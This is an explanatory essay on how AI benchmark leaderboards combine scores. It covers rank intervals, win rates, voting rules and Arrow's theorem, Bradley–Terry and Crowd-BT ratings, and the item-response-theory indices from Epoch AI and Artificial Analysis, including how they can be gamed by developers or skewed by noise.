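Rounding gave a fair picture in this case, since half a point is far too little to separate the models. But it can also make a small gap look larger than a bigger one. On the same list, GPT-5 (44.6) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (44.4) were 0.2 points apart but round to 45 and 44. Gemini 3.5 Flash (55.3) and MiniMax M3 (54.7) were 0.6 points apart, yet both round to 55.

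Publishing scores with decimals would remove these accidents, but readers might then rank models by tenths of a point. It would be better to publish the decimals with an uncertainty interval for the gap.

### Tie groups and rank intervals

A publisher can group models as tied when the gaps between them are within the noise, but some models don't fit into separate groups. If the threshold is ±2.3 points for every pair, then among the models from the v5.0 launch, Opus 5.5 (58) ties with Astra (57), and Astra ties with GPT-6.1 Sol (55). But Opus 5.5 is three points ahead of Sol, which exceeds the threshold. Putting all three in one group hides that difference, and splitting them separates two models that are tied.

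Rank intervals don't need borders. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it.

| Model | Index score, v5.0, 27 October | Clearly ahead of it | Clearly behind it | Rank among these five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 |
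| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

With the ±4.1 threshold for unrelated samples, the top three models would each have a rank range of 1–3, and the other two would each have a range of 4–5. These ranks were out of date the next day, when Artificial Analysis announced Gemini 4 Carbon as the new leader.

In January 2026 the leader was only two points ahead of the third-place model, so if v4.0 was about as noisy, The Decoder's "three-way tie" was the better headline.

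Long lists need a stricter threshold because they involve many comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level. A publisher that corrects for this will report wider rank intervals and more ties for first place.

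## Rankings built from wins and votes

A publisher can rank models by counting how often each one beats the others, instead of averaging their scores. It then doesn't have to decide how many Elo points equal one percentage point on a coding test.

### Mean win rate and average rank

HELM originally ranked models by mean win rate, which is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen benchmark. With *n* benchmarks and *m* models, it is

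$$W_i = \frac{1}{n(m-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{j \neq i} [\,s_{ik} > s_{jk}\,]$$

where the square bracket is 1 if model *i* outscores model *j* on benchmark *k* and 0 otherwise.

The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, ranks *m* models by giving each one *m* − 1 points for first place on a benchmark, *m* − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. A model's points therefore equal the number of rivals it beats. If there are no ties, the mean win rate, the Borda count and the average rank all put the models in the same order.

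In this example with invented models and equal weights, the model with the highest average score is not the one with the highest win rate. Model L affects only the last column.

| | Coding | Science | Knowledge | Documents | Planning | Average | Win rate, J and K only | Win rate with L added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 80 | 75 | 60 | 55 | 64 | **66.8** | 40% | **70%** |
| Model K | 62 | 60 | 61 | 56 | 65 | 60.8 | **60%** | 60% |
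| Model L | 70 | 68 | 50 | 40 | 52 | 56.0 | – | 20% |

Model J's average is six points higher than model K's, but K beats J on three of the five benchmarks. Counting wins gives each of K's one-point leads, which could easily be noise, the same weight as J's leads of 18 and 15 points.

Counting wins would also ignore the size of each lead in real scores. At the launch of v5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 had a small lead over GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond and Astra had a much larger one on the physics problems, but a count of wins gives each model one win. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro Preview by a small fraction of one problem, which would have counted as a full win. Win rates undo the compression that saturated tests cause, but they do so by treating tiny differences as large.

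The main advantage of rankings built from wins and votes is that a benchmark can't dominate them just because its scores are on a larger scale. Multiplying all the scores on one benchmark by the same positive number doesn't change which models win on it.

### How a third model can reverse two others

Adding model L to the table puts J ahead of K, 70% to 60%, though neither model's scores have changed. L loses to J on all five benchmarks but beats K on coding and science, so J gains five wins and K gains three. In effect, a win rate measures the gap between two models by how many other models score between them.

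Developers can exploit this. If J's developer also entered a version of J that scored two points lower on every benchmark, it would have exactly the same effect as L. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Perlitz and others that describes this way of gaming mean win rates. It could also happen without bad intent. Artificial Analysis lists many models at several effort settings, and a lower setting is often a slightly weaker version of the same model. Under a win-rate ranking, a company could benefit from having more settings tested.

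*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on MMLU, an exam-style test with 57 subjects. It ranks 15 models on high school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. When Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, was added, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

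Stanford went back to mean scores in 2025 with its HELM Capabilities leaderboard. A model's mean score stays the same when Stanford adds other models, and the difference between two mean scores shows how far one model leads another. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) also reports mean scores, and its best open-weights model, Qwen3 235B, scored 0.786. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

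### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer way of combining ranks can avoid such problems in every case. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections, and the proof carries over if benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates. With at least two benchmarks and three models, no rule can turn every possible set of benchmark rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

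- If every benchmark ranks model A above model B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single benchmark dictates the overall order whatever the others show.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks order those two, and not on where other models rank.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Majority voting, in which A ranks above B if it wins on more measures, meets all three but may not produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues show this with three models on MMLU's formal logic questions:

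| | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 bytes |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. There is no leader because each model loses to one of the others on two of the three measures.

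Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models, so it doesn't show that every composite index is arbitrary. Benchmark scores also show how far apart the models are. With a fixed normalisation rule, adding a model to a weighted average of scores never changes the order of two others. But the publisher has to decide how many points on one benchmark equal a point on another, which ranks were meant to avoid. With min-max scaling or z-scores, adding a model can change the order of the others, because the scores depend on which models are listed.

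The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, but real benchmarks tend to agree with one another. Gordienko and colleagues tested majority voting on many combinations of models and measures from HELM. It gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It almost always did so with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy plus time and length. The accuracy measures were near-duplicates that differed mainly in how strictly they matched the answer text, so an index of coding, science and knowledge tests would probably fall between those two results.

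If models beat each other in a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats all the models outside it. That seems better than forcing an order on the models in the cycle.

### Diverse benchmarks give less stable rankings

Changing the weights or the set of models compared can alter a ranking only when the benchmarks rank the models differently, so a more varied set of benchmarks should give a less stable ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, using seven leaderboards that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as unrelated as random ones.

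For win-rate leaderboards, one study took the top 20% of models and searched for the combination of lower-ranked models that would most change the order at the top. On more than half of these leaderboards, at least one top model moved half or more of the maximum possible number of places.

For the leaderboards that average scores, researchers simulated replacing some of each task's correct labels with random ones, choosing the proportions that changed the ranking most. If a share *α* of the labels is kept, a ten-point lead shrinks to 10*α* points, which affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying the task's weight by *α*. The experiment therefore also tests how much the ranking depends on the weights, and the test is harsh because *α* could fall to 1% or lower.

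| Leaderboard | Diversity | Share of model pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs reversed was 0.96 across the averaging leaderboards. It was weaker across the win-rate leaderboards, at 0.61, perhaps because Zhang and Hardt had to fill in missing scores.

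The Open LLM Leaderboard's result under milder conditions is more relevant to the choice of weights. When at least half of each task's labels had to be kept, which limits weight changes to a factor of two, 13% of model pairs still changed order and one model moved by 45% of the possible places. Part of this instability may be noise, because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of several thousand models, and tasks often rank nearly equal models differently by chance.

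### What other voting rules change

In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) proposed ranking models by the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees with the individual tasks' rankings on the fewest pairs of models. Finding it exactly takes too long when there are many models, so they approximated it with the Borda count. On each of GLUE, SuperGLUE and the multilingual benchmark XTREME, the top system was the same as under average scores. Lower positions changed, and the system ranked third on XTREME by average score fell to sixth.

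They also found that leaving out some of the tasks changed Borda rankings less than rankings by average score. In a simulation with 20 tasks, a few corrupted tasks ruined the ranking by average score, while a two-stage Borda ranking withstood about ten. But in most of these tests, the corrupted tasks had wider score gaps between systems than the sound ones, which gave them extra influence on the average. Normalising the scores would have removed some of the Borda count's advantage.

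*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and reports larger changes. On GLUE, the human baseline ranked fifteenth by average score but second under two of the rules. On SuperGLUE, it ranked first under three. Humans had the best scores on several tasks, which helped them under rules that reward first places. Whether machines had overtaken people on these tests therefore depended partly on ranking by average score.

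Rofin and colleagues also measured how often newcomers disturb each rule. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. These are averages over 50 repeats, with 28 additions on GLUE and 20 on SuperGLUE:

| Rule | What it rewards | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Points | 0 | 0 |
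| Copeland | Beating more rivals head to head than one loses to | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Minimax | Having no heavy head-to-head defeat | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Plurality | First places | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | Rivals beaten, summed over tasks | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | High places, worth 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 9.1 | 4.2 |

The Borda count, which is equivalent to HELM's old method, is among the least stable voting rules. Copeland's rule is much more stable and produced few ties, while minimax and plurality left most of GLUE's 30 systems tied with at least one other.

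Voting rules still need weights, because someone has to decide how many votes each task gets. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could each beat or tie every rival in head-to-head comparisons under some choice of task weights.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Win rates are unfair if models face different opponents, as they do on Arena, where each visitor compares only two. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, allows for this. It gives each model a strength *θ* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

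$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

This is the logistic curve from test theory, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. A computer finds the model strengths that make the observed results most probable, and the publisher converts them to the Elo scale. Beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they have never been matched directly. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

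The ratings can still depend on who else takes part. If all pairs meet equally often, the ratings rank competitors by total wins, just as a win rate does. If each benchmark in the invented example counts as one match, K leads J by 70 Elo points when only those two compete, but J leads by 53 when L is added. Such reversals would disappear if a single strength explained all the results, but J and L are relatively better at coding and science than K is.

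### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most affect which model ranked first, then refitted the ratings without them. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

| Source of the comparisons | Removals that change first place | Share of all comparisons |
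|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry ratings. If a model is predicted to win 95% of the time, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

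This is a smaller problem for Arena than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes for their influence, and losing two random votes would almost never matter. The two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so very little could change their order, and the result casts no doubt on the large gap between them and the 43rd model. If a leaderboard had reported the tie, removing the votes would have made little difference. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem completely, though, because Huang and colleagues also found arenas where a model was the sole leader even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost that status when they removed a few votes.

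Deliberate manipulation is more worrying because an attacker can choose influential votes too. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

### The Crowd-BT refit of autumn 2026

Judges sometimes prefer the worse answer, and the plain Bradley–Terry model has no way to allow for that. Crowd-BT adds a judge quality *η*, the probability that the judge's verdict matches the true outcome of the comparison. In its usual form, the probability that the judge prefers *i* is

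$$\eta \, p_{ij} + (1 - \eta)(1 - p_{ij})$$

If *η* is 0.9, even a hopeless model should win about 10% of comparisons through judging errors, so an upset does less damage to the favourite's rating. The same allowance widens the gaps between ratings:

| Share of comparisons won | Elo lead, plain Bradley–Terry | Elo lead, Crowd-BT with *η* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 44 |
| 64% | 100 | 127 |
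| 80% | 241 | 338 |
| 89% | 363 | 759 |

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced v4.3.1 of its index with v4.3.2, which switched both Elo components to Crowd-BT: AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, the test with tasks from 44 occupations. For AA-Briefcase, it estimated judge quality from past judgments, separately for analysis and presentation. The simulated matches from the pass/fail checks don't need an adjustment for judge quality, because a fixed comparison of results decides them.

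Artificial Analysis says that ratings shifted but the order of models largely stayed the same. The gaps between models on the index could still have changed. If a 100-point lead on AA-Briefcase became 127 points, as in the table, it would add 0.95 points to the index gap instead of 0.75. The actual effect depends on the estimated judge quality, and the pass/fail part of the rating would make it smaller.

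Artificial Analysis also changed GDPval-AA's anchor, the reference whose fixed rating sets the level of the scale, from human experts at 1000 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort at 1600. Changing an anchor by itself adds the same number to every rating, so it can raise or lower all index scores but doesn't change the gaps between them, unless a rating hits the limits of the index scale. AA-Briefcase, the only Elo component left in v5.0, kept its anchor.

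## Indices that estimate one underlying ability

Item response theory treats tests much as the Bradley–Terry model treats opponents, so a good score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The theory comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses it to put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty.

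In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from the previous high of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* has since listed the best score of any model as 173, so Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have lost about a point though the model has not changed.

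### The formula

The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the same logistic curve, with *C<sub>m</sub>* for the model's ability and *D<sub>b</sub>* for the difficulty of a whole benchmark instead of a single task. It adds a slope for each benchmark, *α<sub>b</sub>*, which determines how fast scores rise with ability around the 50% point. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a small range of ability.

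Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

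The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, which has no maximum score, Epoch AI rescales and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

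Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. The 1,324 scores in the paper fill about 19% of the table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The calculation leaves out missing results rather than counting them as zeros. Scores from models tested on the same two benchmarks show how much harder one is than the other, which makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common.

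School testing uses the same method. In PIRLS, an international reading study, each pupil gets only some of the questions, and item response theory puts all pupils on one scale. The study's designers decide who gets which questions, but which benchmarks an AI model has results on depends on developers, budgets and what was popular when the model came out.

### An easy benchmark and a hard one

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one has a difficulty of 165, both with a slope of 0.1. The formula gives these expected scores, and the last column averages four equally easy benchmarks with the hard one:

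| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average of four easy and one hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50.0% | 2.9% | 40.6 |
| 135 | 62.2% | 4.7% | 50.7 |
| 165 | 97.1% | 50.0% | 87.7 |
| 170 | 98.2% | 62.2% | 91.0 |

The two weakest models are five points apart in ability, and so are the two strongest. Their average test scores differ by about ten points for the weak pair and only about three for the strong pair, because the strong models score almost the same on four of the five tests. An index of ability would show a five-point gap for both pairs.

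The same formula works when results are missing. It predicts that a model with an ability of 150 will score 88% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one. A model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 88% would therefore get the same ability estimate, 150, as a model that took only the hard one and scored 18%.

Real results seldom fit the curves this well. Suppose model M scores 96% on the easy benchmark and 62% on the hard one, while model N scores 98% and 50%. On a plain average, M leads by 79 to 74, and the easy test reduces its lead by one point. On the hard benchmark alone, the formula gives abilities of 169.9 for M and 165.0 for N. A least-squares fit to both benchmarks reduces M's lead only from 4.9 points to 4.8. The easy test has little effect because its curve is so flat at this level that five points of ability change the expected score by about one percentage point.

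### Weights that come from the data

Epoch AI doesn't publish nominal weights for its benchmarks, but some still influence a model's score more than others, partly because their slopes differ. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope than WeirdML, so it is better at separating models whose ability is near its difficulty. Between abilities of 145 and 150, the expected score rises by 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 10 on WeirdML. Between 170 and 175, it rises by only 0.4 points on ARC-AGI and by almost 4 on WeirdML, which makes WeirdML more useful for separating the current leaders.

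The other reason is how much random error the method allows for. Least squares treats an error of two percentage points the same way at 50% and at 98%. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which starts from broad assumptions about the unknown values and narrows them down using the scores. It assumes that the typical error shrinks near the ends of the scale:

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b \sqrt{\mu(1 - \mu)}$$

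Here *μ* is the expected score and *σ<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's typical error at 50%, which the computer also estimates. The assumption is reasonable, since a model that should score 98% can't score much higher. But it treats small differences near the ceiling as stronger evidence of ability than least squares does. The table compares how much information a score gives about a model's ability under the two methods, relative to a score of 50% on the same benchmark. The last column assumes *σ<sub>b</sub>* is 0.1.

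| Expected score | Least squares | Current method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 67% |
| 95% | 4% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 17% |

Saturated tests lose influence among the top models under both methods, but they lose much less under the current one. If both benchmarks in the earlier example had a *σ<sub>b</sub>* of 0.1, M's lead over N would shrink to about 3.6 points. N's two extra points on the easy test would then matter a good deal, although a few errors in the answer key could account for them.

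Epoch AI adjusts scores for known errors in benchmarks and for guessing on multiple-choice tests. It found that 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, were faulty, so it counts a raw score of 57% as full marks and a raw score of 40% as 70%.

The fitting procedure estimates *σ<sub>b</sub>* for each benchmark, so a benchmark whose scores fit the curve badly gets a larger error and less influence. Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. A benchmark fits well when it ranks models much as the other benchmarks do. A test of an unusual but valuable skill could therefore look like a noisy test of general ability and lose influence. Setting weights from the data avoids arguments about whether coding should get 25% or 30%, but the weights don't reflect how much anyone needs each skill.

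### How certain the scores are

The Bayesian method produces thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's published score is the average of its plausible abilities, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Epoch AI published these figures in a table that was current on 2 September 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
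| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The four models scored within 1.4 points of each other. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are slightly less than six points wide, and the fourth model's is more than six. A method can therefore find a tie among the top models even if it doesn't compress the top of the scale.

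Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie on this scale, though. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no interval, and every other interval describes a model's distance from them. GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6, has an interval 2.3 points wide. Claude Fable 5's interval is almost three times as wide. It is a newer model, but it is also much further from the fixed scores, so uncertainty about how far to stretch the scale affects its score more.

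That part of the uncertainty is the same for all the leaders. If the true scale were 10% wider, Claude Fable 5.2's 174 would become 176.4 and GPT-6 Astra's 169 would become 170.9. Both scores would rise by about two points, but the gap between them would grow only from 5 to 5.5. Epoch AI could settle whether one model is ahead by publishing an interval for the difference between the two scores.

Five points is a fairly large gap on this index. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points equal about four months of progress. When the index launched, five points also corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person.

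Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase as going from 85 to 100. This is a good objection, because someone could stretch the top of the scale and bend every benchmark's curve to match without changing any expected score. The models would stay in the same order, but the gaps between them would change.

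### Is there one ability to measure?

The formula uses a single number to describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't do this and that they chose one dimension for simplicity, so it matters how much information is lost.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had already extracted a few shared components from models' benchmark scores and related them to the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues make no assumption about computing power, and a single ability still predicts their scores fairly well. On average, it accounts for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

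They also compared their ability estimates with METR's time horizons, which weren't in their data. The ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough results. Six benchmarks did better, but each had at most 13 models to compare. This check would be weaker today because METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the index.

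These results support a general factor, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Much of this correlation comes from comparing old and small models with new and large ones. Scores in the September table range from 54 points for a small model from 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5, and the models at the top are better than those at the bottom at nearly everything.

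A general score can correlate highly with ability in a given field across hundreds of models and still be a poor guide to which of the top two is better at any given job. Suppose each model's ability in a field differs from its general ability by about 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, it accounts for 96% of the variation in that field. Among a few leaders whose general abilities have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it accounts for only 20%, and the rest comes from their particular strengths.

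Ho and colleagues found such strengths in their own data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predicted scores and several Claude models fell short. They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI (2025), who analysed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation between models. The first was close to the general ability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

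Epoch AI handles this partly by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 160. When Claude Opus 5 came out, Smol AI reported its ECI as 159, two points below Claude Fable 5. But the two models were level on software engineering, so the overall gap would have been little help to a buyer choosing a coding model.

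*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues for giving up the single score altogether, because a benchmark average depends on both the benchmark and the model and so isn't an estimate of what the model can do. In its example, a score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem, and is a poor predictor of the model's average on other mathematics benchmarks. The paper instead estimates properties of the model and of each question, and predicts success from both.

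The ECI does this only for whole benchmarks, whereas item response theory normally uses the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because those answers aren't available for many benchmarks. Lack of data also makes it hard to estimate several abilities at once. Six or eight scores provide little data for estimating a model's coding, mathematics, vision and knowledge separately.

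### The choice of benchmarks is a hidden weight

The choice of benchmarks matters even more when an index has no nominal weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. Epoch AI's list includes both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, two versions of a test of computer use, and both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model with results on both versions of a test can have the same strength counted twice. Epoch AI avoids this for FrontierMath by using only the newer version if a model has taken both.

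Epoch AI also leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, because scores in its index must run from 0 to 1. This rule would exclude the usual form of AA-Briefcase, one of the largest components of the Artificial Analysis index.

The scores depend on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use, keeping largely the same method but adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Few results link Anthropic's benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

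According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the code for the public index is openly available, so outsiders can check the effect of leaving out a benchmark. The *Overview* also states that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper by Ho and colleagues, and that some of the company's researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index itself.

### Uneven coverage

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. When benchmarks favour different kinds of models, a general score based on only four results depends heavily on which benchmarks were used. If three of the four are on coding, the general score mostly reflects coding ability.

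The intervals show part of the problem. Qwen3-Max had a score of 143.8 in September 2026, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so the data didn't rule out that it was as good as GPT-5.4, which scored 156.5. But an interval can only reflect the available results. If a developer publishes four good scores and keeps six bad ones private, the model's overall score will be too high, and the interval won't reveal it. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking and tries to reduce it by running many benchmarks itself and taking results from independent leaderboards, which publish them whether they are flattering or not. The outside results have a different problem, which is that the harness and prompts often vary between models.

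Effort settings add another bias. For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's highest score at any setting, because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. If a model is equally good at four settings and each score has a random error of 3 points, the highest of the four will be about 3 points too high on average. Testing a model at only one setting doesn't raise its score in this way. Models from large companies tend to have more settings and more testers, so they probably benefit.

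The website *LLM Benchmark Results* combines the ECI with other indices and tries to correct for thin coverage. It gives the ECI a weight of up to 30% and lowers that weight for models with wide intervals. This reduces the effect of an uncertain score, but it also means the website can use different formulas for two models in the same ranking.

### Old scores move

Adding a model or benchmark requires a new fit, which can change the scores of models that nobody has retested. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. The first three rows below compare each model's score from around its launch, or from that June, with its score in the September table. The last row compares the September score with the one in a later copy of the model's page.

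| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 159 | 161.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |

These changes are smaller than the intervals, so they are not statistically surprising. They still matter to anyone who compares a score from a launch article with one from a current leaderboard. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude Opus 5 fell from about two points to 0.9, although neither model changed.

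Over a longer period, even the order of models can change. When the index covered 147 models, Epoch AI listed Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) at 146.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 142.5. In September 2026 their scores were 145.8 and 146.9. The older list scored different effort settings separately, so some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain may come from combining its best results.

New, hard benchmarks are the most likely source of such shifts, so a record score that depends on them is the most likely to change later. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because almost all models score near the bottom, where the curve is flat. Suppose the best model so far has an ability of 150 and scores 5%. That result fits a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 179, but also one with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 165. If a new model then scores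 50%, its ability could be either 179 or 165, judging by this benchmark alone. Its results on other benchmarks immediately narrow the range, but estimating this benchmark's curve precisely takes more models with middling scores.

### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis also publishes an ability scale, the Progress Index v1, which it launched on 27 October 2026 together with v5.0 of its weighted-average Intelligence Index. It says that the new index tracks capability over time on "one continuous scale", which the Intelligence Index can't do because each major version has different components. The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader in v4.3 and 12 points behind in v5.0, but readers can't tell from those gaps how much of the change came from the models and how much from the new tests.

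Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. It is therefore a close relative of the ECI, but the description doesn't give the formula, the list of benchmarks or the way the scale is fixed. Scores on the two indices can't be compared directly. The main known differences are in the data:

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | Progress Index v1 |
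|---|---|---|
| Source of results | Epoch AI's own runs, other leaderboards and developers' reports | Artificial Analysis' own evaluations |
| Test conditions | Often differ between models in outside results | The same for all models on a given benchmark |
| Effort setting | Best score on each benchmark, even if the settings differ | The setting with the highest overall score |

Uniform tests prevent cherry-picked results, and using a single setting per model means the score describes something a customer can buy. But the Progress Index depends on one company's choice of tests and graders. A flaw in a harness that Artificial Analysis uses for several benchmarks would affect all of them, while Epoch AI's outside sources are less likely to share a mistake. The two indices also share some tests, including versions of FrontierCode and Humanity's Last Exam, so agreement between them isn't fully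 independent confirmation. Epoch AI's index and the Intelligence Index had already disagreed about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, before Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index.

A continuous scale also needs models with scores on both old and new tests, to link the two. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new releases, so it can get such links through that test. It has stopped reporting AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro, so any link through those two has to come from models it tested before it retired the tests.

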